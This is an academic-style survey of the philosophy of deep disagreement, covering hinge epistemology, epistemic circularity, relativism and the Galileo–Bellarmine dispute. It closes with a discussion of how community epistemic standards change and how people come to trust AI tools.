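Pritchard (2021), in *Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology and Deep Disagreement*, accepts premise 2 but is still an optimist. He argues against the idea that people with different hinges live in closed systems, each with its own standards of evidence and no common ground from which anyone could assess a dispute between them. He thinks this idea comes from taking the variety of hinges too seriously.

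On his account, every particular hinge expresses the same commitment, that one is not radically and fundamentally mistaken in one's beliefs. He calls this the über hinge. The particular hinges that express it depend on a person's other beliefs. A woman in Beijing is certain that she is speaking Chinese and a man in Leeds is certain that he is speaking English, but they share the same certainty about their native language in different circumstances. The same is true of their certainty about their own names.

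This also explains how hinges change. People don't normally check whether they have hands. But a patient waking up in hospital after a serious car accident might well look, and seeing her hands would be a good reason to believe she still had them. Because her other beliefs have changed, the über hinge no longer takes the form of certainty that she has hands. Similarly, if space travel became routine, people might wonder whether they had ever been to the moon, as Pritchard wonders whether he has ever been to Norwich. He is fairly sure he hasn't, but his family might have driven through it on a childhood holiday.

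He grants that some differences between hinges are not superficial. People brought up in a devout community, or in a left-wing commune, may have religious or political hinges that others lack. But he argues that such differences can only be partial. He draws on Donald Davidson's principle of charity, according to which we can understand other people only by interpreting them so that most of what they believe comes out true. If someone's hinges differed too widely from ours, we could not understand her. So any two people who understand each other must share many beliefs and hinges.

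Pritchard concludes that there is always an indirect, or "side-on", way to engage rationally with the other person. Attacking a hinge directly is useless because people do not hold it for reasons. But one can start from beliefs and hinges that both parties share and argue for changes in the other person's wider beliefs. If enough of those change, her hinges may eventually change too. Pritchard thinks the New Atheists, who attacked religious conviction directly, would have done better to argue this way, though they would have had to accept the risk that their opponents could do the same to them.

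### Is the overlap guaranteed?

The argument from charity applies only to people who can understand each other. In *Deep Disagreement and the Virtues of Argumentative and Epistemic Incapacity*, Barris (2018) holds that each side of a deep disagreement finds the other's position literally unintelligible, although he thinks this breakdown can itself lead to unexpected resolutions. If he were right, Pritchard's guarantee would not hold in deep disagreements, which is where people need it. But in the familiar cases, the two sides do understand each other. Richard understands Henry's claim that the Earth is 6,000 years old well enough to know what would follow from it, and Henry understands Richard.

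If Davidson is right, Henry and Richard seem guaranteed to share some beliefs. But the principle of charity ensures only that they share many beliefs, not that those beliefs bear on the question that divides them. Henry can have enough true beliefs about chairs, dinner and the neighbours to be easy to understand, and still hold that scripture outranks observation on the distant past. Shared beliefs often will bear on the disagreement, because most people's beliefs are not neatly separated by topic.

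Sharing the über hinge gives Henry and Richard no common premise to reason from. Each is certain that he himself is not radically mistaken, so they have the same kind of certainty about two different sets of beliefs.

The indirect route may also be blocked. Before giving his own view, Pritchard sets out the worry that religious believers will always judge particular questions in a way that protects their religious hinges. Overlap does not remove this worry, because a hinge can affect which new beliefs a person accepts. In the village that settles questions about the past by scripture, the neighbours accept everything the geologist says about the layers in the cliff without changing their beliefs about the past.

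Suppose Richard takes the indirect route and, over ten years, argues Henry out of one belief after another, each time with reasons Henry accepts, until Henry no longer doubts the great age of the Earth. Every step was rational persuasion, but if premise 2 is true, Henry's new attitude to the hinge is no more rational than his old one, so by Ranalli's definition they still have not reached a rational resolution. They have reached agreement by rational steps, which most people would gladly settle for, but the same process could equally have led Richard towards believing Genesis.

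Pritchard admits that resolving a deep disagreement may be practically impossible. He claims only that hinges do not rule it out in principle, and his arguments support that much.

### Would suspending judgement be enough?

Feldman (2005) replies to Fogelin more directly. He thinks a disagreement can be rationally resolved whenever some way of presenting arguments and evidence would make agreement the rational response, and that people can agree by suspending judgement. Suppose two fans disagree about how many triples a baseball player hit, and two equally good record books give different figures. Both fans should say that they don't know, which Feldman says resolves their disagreement but not the issue.

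He extends this to framework propositions, arguing that even if they were beyond rational assessment, people ought to suspend judgement about them on recognising that others hold different ones and that they themselves have no argument for their own. Premise 2 would then lead to a resolution after all. This depends on whether people can suspend judgement about a hinge. Richard could perhaps do so about the age of the Earth, though he would have to give up most of his geology. Nobody could do so about the reliability of memory, because they would have to rely on memory to keep track of the arguments.

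Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, objects that Feldman makes success too easy. She borrows Isaac Levi's view that each party to a disagreement starts with a stock of claims they treat as certain. If one is certain of a claim *h* and the other of not-*h*, they can begin a joint inquiry by each dropping the disputed claim. They then have a consensus, but only on "*h* or not-*h*", which gives them no information. Henderson calls an argument productive only if it adds to what the parties have in common, and a resolution substantial only if they end up with common ground on everything important to the issue.

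Henderson's standard fits Fogelin's examples better than Feldman's does. If both sides in the abortion debate suspended judgement about the moral status of the fetus, legislators would still have to permit abortion or forbid it, and the agreement would not help them decide. Feldman can fairly reply that people who discover that their view rested on an unsupported principle have learned something. Henderson accepts this as progress of a sort, but it is far from the agreement people usually want from such arguments.

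In *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, Lugg (1986) thinks that people often begin with little agreement on the matter in dispute and arrive at shared beliefs by arguing. They bring out unsuspected strengths in their own position and weaknesses in the other, and sometimes have to change their position as a result. Lugg is tempted by a policy of always suspending judgement on the disputed questions and working from whatever the parties share, but rejects it because it discards most of what they have to argue with. He agreed with Fogelin that nobody could settle the dispute over affirmative action at the time, but thought the two sides were already moving towards a position both could live with.

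People are still arguing about it forty years later, though Lugg never said how long agreement would take. A more serious difficulty is that a position both sides can live with might be a truce rather than agreement. Henderson also asks whether techniques like Lugg's count as rational argument or as the kind of persuasion that Fogelin thought was all people had left. The answer presumably depends on the technique. Showing someone that their view has a consequence they already find unacceptable gives them a reason by their own standards, but describing a rival view so attractively that they warm to it might not.

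### Sharing rules instead of beliefs

Phillips (2008), in *Investigating the Shared Background Required for Argument*, thinks Fogelin was misled by his examples. Two people deciding which shop to visit first hardly disagree, so naturally they settle the matter by appealing to what they both know. In Phillips's view, people who share less can still argue. A palaeobiologist, for example, can explain to a layman why all living things have a common ancestor by supplying the facts he lacks. An argument can also succeed even if nobody changes their mind immediately. Phillips compares changing a belief to pulling a tooth, which may need weeks of wiggling first.

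She returns to the baseball fans, whom she names Boris and Doris. Fogelin thought it was a waste of time to talk to someone who wasn't convinced by the record book. But Boris may have found many errors in other books from the same publisher, or he may have attended every game that season. In either case, Doris should consider whether the book is wrong, and they can go on arguing.

According to Phillips, people with different hinges need to share a set of commitments about how to argue, and some skill at it. They must be willing to defend a belief when someone challenges it, let each other speak, respond rationally to evidence, and be honest and clear. They must also be able to find out what they disagree about, which requires a basic shared vocabulary. If one person means the creator of the universe by "God" and another means a spirit that unifies it, they can argue about God's existence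 for hours without touching on anything they disagree about. Phillips admits that all this is harder for people whose beliefs are far apart. Two doctors with opposed views on bioethics and only minutes to decide about a patient will not work through their dispute. But she regards these as practical obstacles, which people can learn to overcome.

This works well for Boris and Doris, who both think that a publisher's past errors count against its books. But if Boris had learned the figure in a dream, and thought dreams more reliable than print, he could be honest, clear and willing to defend himself at length without giving Doris anything she could count as a reason. He would also insist that he was responding rationally to the evidence. Responding rationally to the evidence is on Phillips's list, but it is itself an epistemic standard, and people in a deep disagreement may accept the wording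 while disagreeing about what it requires. Phillips makes a good case that people can argue without sharing beliefs about the topic, but this doesn't settle whether they can argue without sharing standards.

### Should the disagreement itself make anyone less sure?

Kappel (2021), in *Higher Order Evidence and Deep Disagreement*, argues that even if Henry and Richard cannot settle the matter by argument, the mere fact that they disagree should not lower their confidence. He starts from a case of Christensen's. A man solves a mathematical problem correctly, and then a credible source tells him that he has unknowingly swallowed a pill that ruins people's ability to solve such problems. The man has learned nothing about mathematics, but he should become less confident in his answer because he now has higher-order evidence, which is evidence about whether he has reasoned well.

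Kappel distinguishes between relying on an unreliable method of reasoning and making a mistake in using a reliable one. The more reason people have to think they have done either, the less confident they should be in their conclusion. Ordinary disagreement often gives them such a reason, even when the other person is less expert. If a senior doctor gets a certain kind of diagnosis right 80% of the time and her junior colleague 60%, she should still reconsider when he disagrees.

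Kappel thinks this reason disappears in a deep disagreement. His example is Ann, who believes the geologists about the age of the Earth, and Beth, who believes the Bible. Ann can fully explain Beth's answer by Beth's reliance on the Bible, which Ann considers a hopeless guide to the question. So Beth's answer is no sign that Ann has made a mistake or that her method is bad. Similarly, if you have good reason to think a friend's watch is inaccurate, you don't doubt your own when your friend tells you a different time. Beth can say the same about Ann's geology, and Kappel concludes that neither should become less confident.

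Feldman would have Ann and Beth both suspend judgement if neither had an argument for her own method. Ann has no argument for her method that doesn't rely on it, but that was already true before she met Beth. If that were enough to require her to suspend judgement, she should have done so before they met, and everyone who trusts their eyesight should do the same. So Kappel seems right that meeting Beth makes little difference by itself. Someone might reply that meeting Beth taught Ann that a sensible person can find the other method obvious. How much this should trouble Ann depends on whether she may use geology to judge how sensible Beth is being, which the two sides in this debate disagree about.

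Kappel's conclusion is uncomfortable because one of the two women is probably using a very unreliable method, and on his account their disagreement gives her no reason to suspect it. He also assumes that both women understand what their disagreement rests on, which he admits is unrealistic. If Beth knew only that many people had independently concluded that the Earth was very old, and she had no idea why, she would have good reason to hesitate.

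### Irresolvable by whose standards?

Feldman and the pessimists may not be contradicting each other. In *Rationally irresolvable disagreement*, Melchior (2023) develops his distinction between objective and subjective rationality into a theory of when a disagreement is irresolvable. He counts a disagreement as resolvable if the parties have a method available that would bring them to agree if they used it. The method has to be something they can carry out, so if lightning struck Henry and left him believing in an ancient Earth, that would not show that his disagreement with Richard had been resolvable. A disagreement also doesn't become irresolvable in any interesting sense just because the parties run out of petrol on the way to an expert they both trust.

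A subjectively rational resolution requires both parties to believe that the method is proper and that the attitude they reach by it is rational. The method does not have to be good, so two people who believe in crystal balls can resolve a disagreement in this sense by consulting one. A disagreement is rationally irresolvable when honest parties have no available method that both think proper.

Melchior describes small changes that would let the creationist and the scientist settle the age of the Earth. The creationist might accept one geological method as capable of overriding scripture, the scientist might accept one passage of the Bible as capable of overriding the geological evidence, or both might trust a religious leader who is also a trained geologist. Melchior thinks we would then no longer call their disagreement deep. Henry and Richard may share thousands of beliefs and hinges,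 but Pritchard's overlap would have to include at least one method that both accept for the question they disagree on, or a way of coming to accept one.

The theory also explains why Feldman's solution so rarely satisfies the people involved. Feldman has objective rationality in mind, and perfectly rational people would both suspend judgement if no proper method existed. But Henry and Richard each think they already have a proper method, so neither sees any reason to suspend judgement.

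Melchior asks whether the parties could agree while their beliefs about rationality stay fixed. If someone joined another culture and its education gradually gave him its standards, he would come to agree with its members, but Melchior would still count the original disagreement as irresolvable. Suppose this happened to Henry in Richard's community. His old standards would never have recommended the change. If he had instead changed by Pritchard's indirect route, his old standards would have supported each new belief along the way. But Henry might find it hard to tell afterwards which way he had changed.

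## Are some standards of evidence better than others, and who could show it?

Near the end of *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein imagines people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist. If we call them wrong, he asks, aren't we using our own "language-game", our practice of asking and answering, as a base from which to attack theirs? When two irreconcilable principles meet, "each man declares the other a fool and heretic". Wittgenstein would still offer the other man reasons, but he doubts they would go far: "At the end of reasons comes persuasion." His example of persuasion is missionaries converting natives. Fogelin quotes these remarks, numbered 608 to 612, to support his view that no rational procedure can settle a deep disagreement.

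People often confuse two claims that the passage suggests. The first is that the physicist cannot show the oracle's followers that their standards are worse than hers, and the second is that their standards are not worse. Wittgenstein comes close to asserting the first, but he only asks questions about whether the followers are wrong.

An example from Jonathan Vogel helps separate whether a standard is reliable from whether anyone can show that it is. A driver called Roxanne looks at her gas gauge many times, each time noting the reading and concluding from it alone that the tank is that full. She then decides that the gauge is reliable. Melchior (2021), in *Skeptical Arguments and Deep Disagreement*, points out that this could not persuade a passenger who doubted the gauge, because he would doubt every reading. A dipstick might persuade him, if he trusted dipsticks. Without one, Roxanne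 could not show him that the gauge was accurate, but it would still be either accurate or inaccurate. Melchior thinks several famous arguments for scepticism make the same mistake. They show that argument cannot persuade some people, without showing that people know nothing.

### Grading a method by its own answers

In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) asks how anyone could check that sense perception is reliable. A woman thinks there is a goldfinch outside her window, and her husband confirms it by looking. They could use a camera instead, but someone would have to look at the photographs. However many instruments they add, someone must eventually read one. A long list of confirmed sightings would provide good inductive support for trusting perception, except that every item on the list depends on perception.

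The argument is not circular in the usual sense, because its premises are all about goldfinches and the like and do not include the conclusion. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains, people cannot consider themselves justified in accepting those premises unless they already assume that perception is reliable. Henry and Richard both ran into this epistemic circularity when they defended scripture and fossils.

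Suppose the physicist and the oracle each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about things nobody can observe, such as what the valley was like ten thousand years ago. They agree on 70. If the physicist's followers mark both sets of answers by physics, she scores 100 and the oracle scores 70. If the oracle's followers mark them by the oracle's answers, the scores are reversed.

Each side can say as much for itself as the other can, but the marks do not show that the two methods are equally good. On each of the 30 disputed questions, exactly one of them is right. If the physicist is right on *b* of these, the oracle is right on 30 − *b*. Since they do equally well on the other 70, the gap between their true scores is 2*b* − 30, which could be as large as 30 points in either direction and is zero only if *b* is 15. The marks also do not show that the 70 shared answers are correct, since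 both methods could be wrong about those.

Suppose they then answer 40 more questions, this time about things both sides can observe, such as whether a well dug in a certain place will strike water. The physicist gets 36 right and the oracle 22, which is little better than tossing a coin. Both sides check the answers and get the same totals.

This breaks the tie if both sides accept that outcomes count, but the oracle's followers might not accept that. They could hold that the oracle was right about every well and that impure diggers drove the water away. Or they could admit that the oracle is poor at finding water and deny that this has any bearing on the distant past. The physicist will reply that a source that does badly where people can check it deserves less trust where they can't. That seems right, but it is another epistemic standard, and the followers would have to accept it before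 her reply could persuade them.

Alston notes that successful prediction cannot give perception a non-circular defence either, because people check predictions by looking. This circularity does not matter in the case of the wells, because both sides trust their eyes and can use them to check the predictions.

Alston's more surprising claim is that an epistemically circular argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose that someone is justified in believing there is a goldfinch whenever it looks to her as if there is one and she has no strong reason to think otherwise. Then her beliefs about goldfinches can be justified before she has shown that her eyes are reliable, and together those beliefs can support the conclusion that her eyes are reliable. The argument cannot persuade someone who rejects perception even in practice, because he would not accept its premises. But Alston thinks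 this limits whom she can convince without reducing what she knows.

The oracle's followers could argue in the same way if a similar principle held for the oracle's answers. Alston thinks such a principle can hold only for a source that is in fact reliable. If he is right, the physicist's 100 out of 100 might justify her confidence while the oracle's 100 out of 100 justifies nothing, even though the two checks look the same to the people relying on them. One standard could then be worse than another even if no one could show it, but neither side would have a way to find out whether its own source is reliable.

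Alston also concedes that nobody can justify everything at once. If the physicist tries to show that she is justified in trusting perception, and then that she is justified in believing whatever she used to show it, she will be relying on perception again within a few steps. The same circularity would arise with any other source of belief. Kusch, in *Epistemic Relativism and Pluralism*, reports that Alston later wrote almost four hundred pages defending mystical perception, the experience of God seeming to tell someone something, and argued that it is no worse off than eyesight, which also lacks a non-circular proof. So the reasoning that supports the physicist's trust in her eyes may also support some of her opponents' trust in their own sources.

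### From "nobody can show it" to "there is nothing to show"

Epistemic relativism is the view that beliefs are justified only relative to a set of standards, and that no set is correct in itself. Boghossian (2008), in *Replies to Wright, MacFarlane and Sosa*, rejects this view but explains it by comparison with Einstein's discovery that two events are simultaneous only relative to a frame of reference, and that no frame is more correct than another. Likewise, the relativist thinks that under one set of standards Galileo's observations justify believing that the Earth moves, that under another they don't, and that there is no further fact about whether they really do.

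Boghossian's main attack on relativism is his book *Fear of Knowledge* (2006). MacFarlane's *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes* sets out the argument the book was meant to answer, which goes roughly like this.

1. Two parties draw incompatible conclusions from the same evidence because they start from different fundamental principles.
2. Each can defend its principles only by relying on them.
3. So neither can know whose principles are correct.
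4. If there were facts about whose principles are correct, people could in principle know them.
5. So there are no such facts, and justification is relative to a set of principles.

Epistemic circularity supports step 2, which is only about what can be shown. To conclude that no standards are worse than others, the relativist also needs steps 3 and 4. Alston would reject step 3, because he thinks people can know that a source is reliable without being able to prove it to a doubter. Someone could also reject step 4 and accept that some facts about justification can't be known. Boghossian sees little point in defending such facts, so he attacks the move from step 2 to step 3.

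He argues that everyone has a "blind entitlement" to use the epistemic system they already have, without first showing that it is correct. This resembles Crispin Wright's default entitlement to trust one's hinges. Meeting a rival system gives people a reason to doubt their own only if the rival is real, coherent, different in its fundamental principles, and impressive in its track record. The strange logic of imaginary aliens is not a real rival, and an oracle that is right about 22 wells out of 40 does not have an impressive track record.

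Vanrie and Van Dyck (2021), in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Galileo*, reply that relativists can grant everyone the right to use the system they have. Relativists deny that this right puts anyone in a position to establish that the system is correct. Appealing to track records is also difficult, since the oracle's followers think theirs is superb. Boghossian's test works well for the physicist deciding whether to worry about the oracle, but the followers could apply it too and be just as reassured.

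### Galileo and the Cardinal

Boghossian also doubts that history supplies any real examples of fundamentally different systems. He examines the case Richard Rorty made famous, the dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine about whether the Earth goes round the Sun. In March 1616 the Church suspended Copernicus's book "until corrected", a week after the Inquisition had judged his central claim absurd in philosophy and formally heretical. Bellarmine was the most influential cardinal in both bodies responsible.

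Boghossian says that Galileo relied on observation, deduction and induction, and that Bellarmine added a principle of revelation, that the Bible gives reason to believe certain things about the heavens. But Bellarmine also used observation to read his Bible, induction to expect the same words in it the next day, and deduction to work out what followed from them. He also used his eyes to see that the Moon was half full. Boghossian argues that it would be arbitrary to trust his eyes about the Moon but let scripture overrule them about the planets. He concludes that either Bellarmine's system was incoherent, or he shared Galileo's principles and held an unusual belief, that there was ordinary evidence that the Bible was the word of God.

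MacFarlane objects that Boghossian's principles give people only provisional reasons for belief, which other reasons can outweigh. Observation and induction often conflict, as when a straight stick looks bent in water, yet nobody concludes that a system containing both is incoherent. Bellarmine could likewise coherently treat revelation as another principle and weigh it against the rest.

The historical record further weakens Boghossian's argument. He repeats a story that Bellarmine refused to look through the telescope, but Vanrie and Van Dyck point out that, according to the history book Boghossian relies on, Bellarmine did look and then asked the Jesuit astronomers in Rome for their opinion. Bellarmine accepted what Galileo had seen, including that Venus goes through a full cycle of phases like the Moon's, which meant that Venus circles the Sun.

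The phases of Venus did not show that the Earth goes round the Sun. Tycho Brahe's model, in which the planets go round the Sun while the Sun goes round a stationary Earth, predicts exactly the same phases. Astronomers had known since antiquity that incompatible models could fit the same observations, and most in the sixteenth century doubted that they could ever pick out the true one. So Bellarmine had a reason for treating the two cases differently. He thought people could directly observe the Moon, and even the Sun's motion across the sky, but nobody could ever observe whether the heavens were arranged as Copernicus said.

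Galileo, like Bellarmine, believed that the Bible was the word of God and could not be false, though people could misread it. Kusch describes their dispute in terms of three kinds of claim about nature. If someone had demonstrated a claim, both men thought any biblical passage that seemed to contradict it must be figurative. If nobody could ever demonstrate it, both thought the Bible should decide. They disagreed about claims that someone might demonstrate but hadn't yet. Galileo, who admitted he had no proof, wanted the Church to wait. Bellarmine thought the literal reading stood until there was a proof, and that astronomers could meanwhile use the Copernican system as a device for calculation. He probably also thought no proof was possible.

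Vanrie and Van Dyck show how hard it was for either man to persuade the other. Galileo trusted that new discoveries would keep favouring Copernicus until only one system was left. This went well beyond what anyone then meant by a demonstration. Bellarmine extended a rule about matters of faith to everything the Bible states, reasoning that God was the speaker. Galileo complained that his opponents begged the question by using scripture to cast doubt on astronomy when astronomy had already cast doubt on their reading of scripture. Bellarmine could have made the same complaint about Galileo's use of astronomy to challenge that reading.

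MacFarlane suggests a middle position in which people share a rule for changing their minds but start with different degrees of confidence. Suppose an observation is ten times more likely if the Earth moves than if it stands still. Someone who began at even odds should now put the odds at 10 to 1 that it moves. Someone who began at 1,000 to 1 against should still put them at 100 to 1 against. Both have followed the same rule, Bayesian updating, and three more independent observations of the same strength would bring the doubter to 10 to 1 in favour.

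This describes many disagreements well, but perhaps not this one. The phases of Venus were as likely on Tycho's model as on Copernicus's, so they should not have changed anyone's odds between the two. And if Bellarmine thought that no astronomical observation could distinguish the models, more observations would have made no difference to him. According to Vanrie and Van Dyck, he thought Galileo's evidence was no evidence at all for a moving Earth, rather than weak evidence for it.

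Vanrie and Van Dyck conclude that Galileo and Bellarmine proceeded equally rationally, and that there was no fact about which of them was more rational. Boghossian's charge of arbitrariness does seem to fail. But their conclusion covers only two responses to a new situation, by men who shared a tradition and drew their reasons from it. They also say it would have been irrational for Bellarmine to ignore the telescope, so their argument does not automatically extend to the oracle.

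It is also less clear that the two approaches remained equal. Later astronomers detected effects of the Earth's motion in the apparent positions of the stars. Vanrie and Van Dyck anticipate this objection, arguing that later evidence shows only that people built fruitfully on Galileo's approach, since anyone who appeals to that evidence is already weighing it in his way. Yet Bellarmine agreed that a real demonstration of the Earth's motion would require the Church to reinterpret the Bible. His own rule would have required him to change his mind if he had accepted the later findings as a demonstration, though we cannot know whether he would have.

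### Relativism without equality

Kusch defends relativism by giving up Boghossian's picture of an epistemic system, in which a few fundamental principles support all the others. He lists ten points on which Galileo and Bellarmine agreed and ten on which they differed, covering theology, physics, common sense and how to read the Bible. He finds it impossible to say which of these beliefs rested on which. Each man could defend any part of his view by appealing to other parts, depending on who was attacking it. For Kusch, two systems are fundamentally different when it is hard to imagine a rational defender of one persuading a rational defender of the other, and changing sides would feel like a trauma or a revolution in thought.

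That is a good description of a deep disagreement. But it defines systems as different when persuasion between them fails, so it supports only the claim about what can be shown. Kusch adds that there was no neutral vantage point from which to decide between the two men, but it doesn't follow that there was nothing to decide. He also allows the relativist to reject some systems as defective, so a relativist need not defend every oracle.

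Johnson (2025), in *Belief beyond reason*, goes further and gives up the idea that all epistemic systems are equally good. Johnson's view, "radical relativist hinge epistemology", holds that a belief is justified only relative to an epistemic system, that there are or could be several such systems, that some of them are incompatible, and that nobody can evaluate them from outside every system. Johnson argues that relativists would contradict this view if they added that all the systems are equally valid, as many people assume they must. Declaring the systems equal would require comparing them from the neutral standpoint that relativists say does not exist.

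Johnson holds that a claim is a hinge because of the part it plays in a person's thinking, so almost any claim can be one, including a false or vicious one. Like Pritchard, Johnson holds that people are too certain of their hinges for any evidence to count directly against them, and adds that this is so even if the evidence is sound and the hinge is false. Johnson's examples include racist hinges, which can stop people from hearing testimony as evidence at all. Those who do not share such a hinge may still criticise it from their own perspective, and need not regard the racist's view as equally good.

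Boghossian objects that relativism makes disagreement disappear. If Galileo means only that his belief is justified by his own standards, and Bellarmine means the same about his, both can be right and they have nothing to argue about. Johnson replies that only justification is relative. When one man says that the Earth moves and the other says that it doesn't, they contradict each other, and at most one is right.

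Johnson doesn't spell out one consequence of this reply. If it is simply true or false that the Earth moves, or that there is water under a field, then some standards lead people to more true beliefs than others. The physicist's 36 and the oracle's 22 measure such a difference, which would exist even if nobody had dug the wells. Johnson can still deny that either method is more justified from a neutral point of view. But a relativist about justification doesn't have to be a relativist about accuracy, and accuracy is a large part of what most people mean by a better standard of evidence.

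### When outsiders change a community's standards

Suppose conquerors take over the schools of a town that has always trusted physicists, and two generations later everyone there consults an oracle instead. Nobody argued the townspeople out of their old standards, and they are content with the new ones. Has the town lost anything?

Alston and Boghossian can both say that it has, if the old standards were better, whether or not anyone can prove it to the townspeople. But Boghossian's blind entitlement, as he states it, covers the system people find themselves with, however they came to have it. So the grandchildren may be entitled to trust the oracle, and if they check it against its own answers, it will score 100 out of 100.

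A relativist of the kind Boghossian describes can say that the grandchildren hold many unjustified beliefs by the old standards, and that their grandparents did by the new ones. This relativist thinks neither verdict is more correct, and so can record the change in the town's standards but cannot say it was for the worse. Relativism attracts many people because it seems to protect weaker cultures from the judgement of stronger ones. MacFarlane reports Boghossian's reply that if the powerful cannot criticise the oppressed, the oppressed cannot criticise the powerful either. The townspeople would have no better ground for objecting to the conquerors' schools than the conquerors had for objecting to the old ones.

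Vanrie and Van Dyck's account focuses on how the change came about. Galileo and Bellarmine both extended standards they already had, and each could give reasons that drew on their shared tradition. The conquerors gave the town no such reasons. Someone who accepts this account could therefore criticise the process without claiming that the oracle is a worse guide than the physicist. The same criticism would apply if the conquerors had switched a town from trusting an oracle to trusting physicists.

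Johnson's relativist can say that the town is worse off, speaking from her own perspective, as she thinks everyone must. She need not treat the townspeople's contentment as equally good evidence. The townspeople can answer from their own perspective that their grandparents lived in ignorance. As long as some people keep the old standards, someone can still justifiably complain. If the conquerors ran every school in the world, the oracle would be no more accurate than before, but there might be nobody left who was justified in thinking it inaccurate.

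Some of the losses would not depend on anyone's theory of justification. With the oracle right 22 times in 40, the town will dig many more dry wells than it used to. Even the strictest relativist about justification can count them, because whether a well has water is a separate question from what justifies a belief. The grandchildren could count them too, but if their schools have taught them to blame a dry well on the people who dug it, they will go thirsty without ever having a reason, by their own standards, to doubt the oracle.

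## How do a community's standards change, and how could AI change them?

The townspeople lost their old standards because conquerors took over the schools, but most communities change theirs without being conquered. Children pick up standards from adults they trust, and newcomers copy the people around them. People gradually come to use words differently, and they stop working out for themselves what someone else can tell them. AI systems could take part in all of this, since people now learn from them, write with them and take their advice. Philosophers have described in some detail how such changes happen among people, but claims about what AI would add are mostly conjecture.

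### Upbringing and trust

A child who learns at school that the Earth is very old can't first check whether her teacher is reliable, because she doesn't yet know how anyone would check. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, argues from passages in *On Certainty* that everyone acquires their hinges this way. Children rely without question on adults, on their own senses and memory, and later on textbooks. From these they get a language and ways of finding things out, and only then can they ask whether the teacher was competent or the textbook contains a mistake. Coliva calls this unquestioning reliance hinge trust. She thinks it is trust in its most basic form, and that people can have it towards objects and institutions as well as other people.

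Coliva argues that people need to have trusted something before they can tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. If humans had waited for enough evidence before trusting one another, she says, they would have died out. She does not think this makes children gullible, because gullible people ignore or play down good signs that someone is untrustworthy, and small children cannot yet read those signs. It becomes rational to distrust a source when it fails in normal conditions, either repeatedly or on something important. Galileo grew up with the hinge that the Earth was at the centre of the universe, found reasons to treat it as a mere hypothesis, and then gave it up.

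In *Hinges and AI*, Coliva (2026) extends this account to AI. Hinge trust has no moral element, so she thinks it explains the trust people have in AI tools, when they have it, better than the view of some philosophers that trusting someone involves expecting goodwill or commitment from them. That view makes it hard to see how anyone could trust a machine. Coliva distinguishes this trust from the question of whether the tools deserve it, which she thinks is the real subject of most current debate.

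Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that generative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that produce text or images, does not deserve trust. He grants that it is usually right, but compares it to a parachute that opens 99% of the time but, because of a design flaw, nearly fails on every jump. He argues that nobody should trust such a parachute, because trust requires what he calls safety, meaning that the outcome could not easily have failed to happen. He thinks knowledge requires safety too. A woman who believes her lottery ticket has lost, just because the odds are so long, is almost certainly right, but she doesn't know it, because she would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. She would know it if she had read the result in a good newspaper.

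In Pritchard's view, chatbots are like the flawed parachute. They sometimes invent facts and sources, and usually withdraw them as soon as a user objects. He takes this as a sign that accuracy was not essential to how the system produced the answer, and that it was neither honestly mistaken nor lying. So someone who believes a claim only because a chatbot produced it does not know it, even if it is true. People can still gain knowledge by using AI if they have independent support, for instance because they look for errors and check what they find.

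The strength of this argument depends on how easily a given system goes wrong, which varies between systems. Pritchard argues that these systems don't really see, because tiny changes to an image, invisible to people, can ruin a system's description of it. He cites a 2019 study for this, which predates the chatbots he is writing about. He accepts that developers could make AI trustworthy, at least in the way a good parachute is, by solving the problems that make it unsafe.

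Coliva and Pritchard could both be right. People might come to trust AI as they trust their eyesight, whether or not AI deserves that trust. They would then find Pritchard's advice hard to follow, because it is difficult to check a source they have stopped questioning.

Suppose Ana uses an AI assistant to identify mushrooms. At first she checks its answers against a field guide, but after two hundred correct ones she stops. Her reliance is still an ordinary belief, because if a friend fell ill after eating one of the mushrooms, she would take that as evidence against the assistant. Her reliance becomes a hinge once she would no longer count anything as evidence that the assistant was wrong. If the guide disagreed with the assistant, she would conclude that the guide was out of date, and if her friend fell ill, she would conclude that he had cooked the mushrooms badly. Coliva points out that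 people explain away apparent evidence against a hinge in this way. A man who buys two apples and three pears but finds only four pieces of fruit in his bag does not revise his arithmetic.

Her son might reach the same point faster. Suppose he learned from the assistant what a mushroom's gills are, which books are good and when to doubt a source. He could still catch its mistakes, as pupils catch their teachers' mistakes, if what he learned includes methods for checking the assistant itself. Coliva doesn't put it this way, but on her account the natural way to separate learning from corruption seems to be whether trusting a source gives children the means to criticise it. A child who gains only ways of confirming the source is like Roxanne, who checked her gas gauge against its own readings.

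Coliva also holds that hinge trust needs no justification, because it involves dependence on others but no risk. This claim is easier to accept about a child's trust in its parents than about trust in an AI product that a company can redesign overnight.

Having more than one teacher protects most children. A boy with parents, friends and a school will eventually hear them disagree with the assistant, and he can see for himself whether the bus comes when it should. The protection would be weaker if his parents and teachers had got their answers from the same assistant. He would then seem to have the independent support that Pritchard asks for, but all of it would come from one source. Nobody has yet watched a generation grow up like this, so we don't know how many children would end up like Ana's son.

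### Local rules about whom to believe

People keep adjusting their standards as adults, mostly to fit in. In *Bad social norms rather than bad believers*, Müller (2024) asks why people hold on to beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, that conflict with the relevant experts and plenty of available evidence. Müller thinks many of them are doing what they rightly feel their community expects, whereas many philosophers blame bias or lazy thinking. Every community has norms about how to inquire and whom to believe, such as "Respect your elders" or "Do your own research!" People form bad beliefs when these norms don't reliably lead to knowledge.

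The norms shape what Müller, following the philosopher Carolina Flores, calls an epistemic style. A style includes how much evidence people want before they believe something, what kinds of evidence they consider relevant and whose word they accept. People in the Rationalist community, for example, try to reason by the rules of probability, while Black feminist thinkers prioritize testimony from people with personal experience of the matter.

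Some norms restrain people who would gain by breaking them. A scientist could publish flashier findings if she lowered her standard of statistical evidence, but she would lose her colleagues' respect. Other norms help people who want the truth but don't know where to look. When a new father asks a parents' group about his baby's rash, he learns whom the group believes. If the group has a bad norm, he may end up with a false belief by doing what any sensible newcomer would do, and Müller would mainly blame the group for it.

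In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue that a behaviour is a norm when people across a community conventionally approve of it or disapprove of the alternative, and that precedent sustains these reactions. People follow some norms that nobody could state precisely, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Norms are often arbitrary and change over time, but no individual can change them alone. If norms about evidence are like other norms, a villager who starts citing the geologist's rocks will get odd looks, and will probably stop after enough of them.

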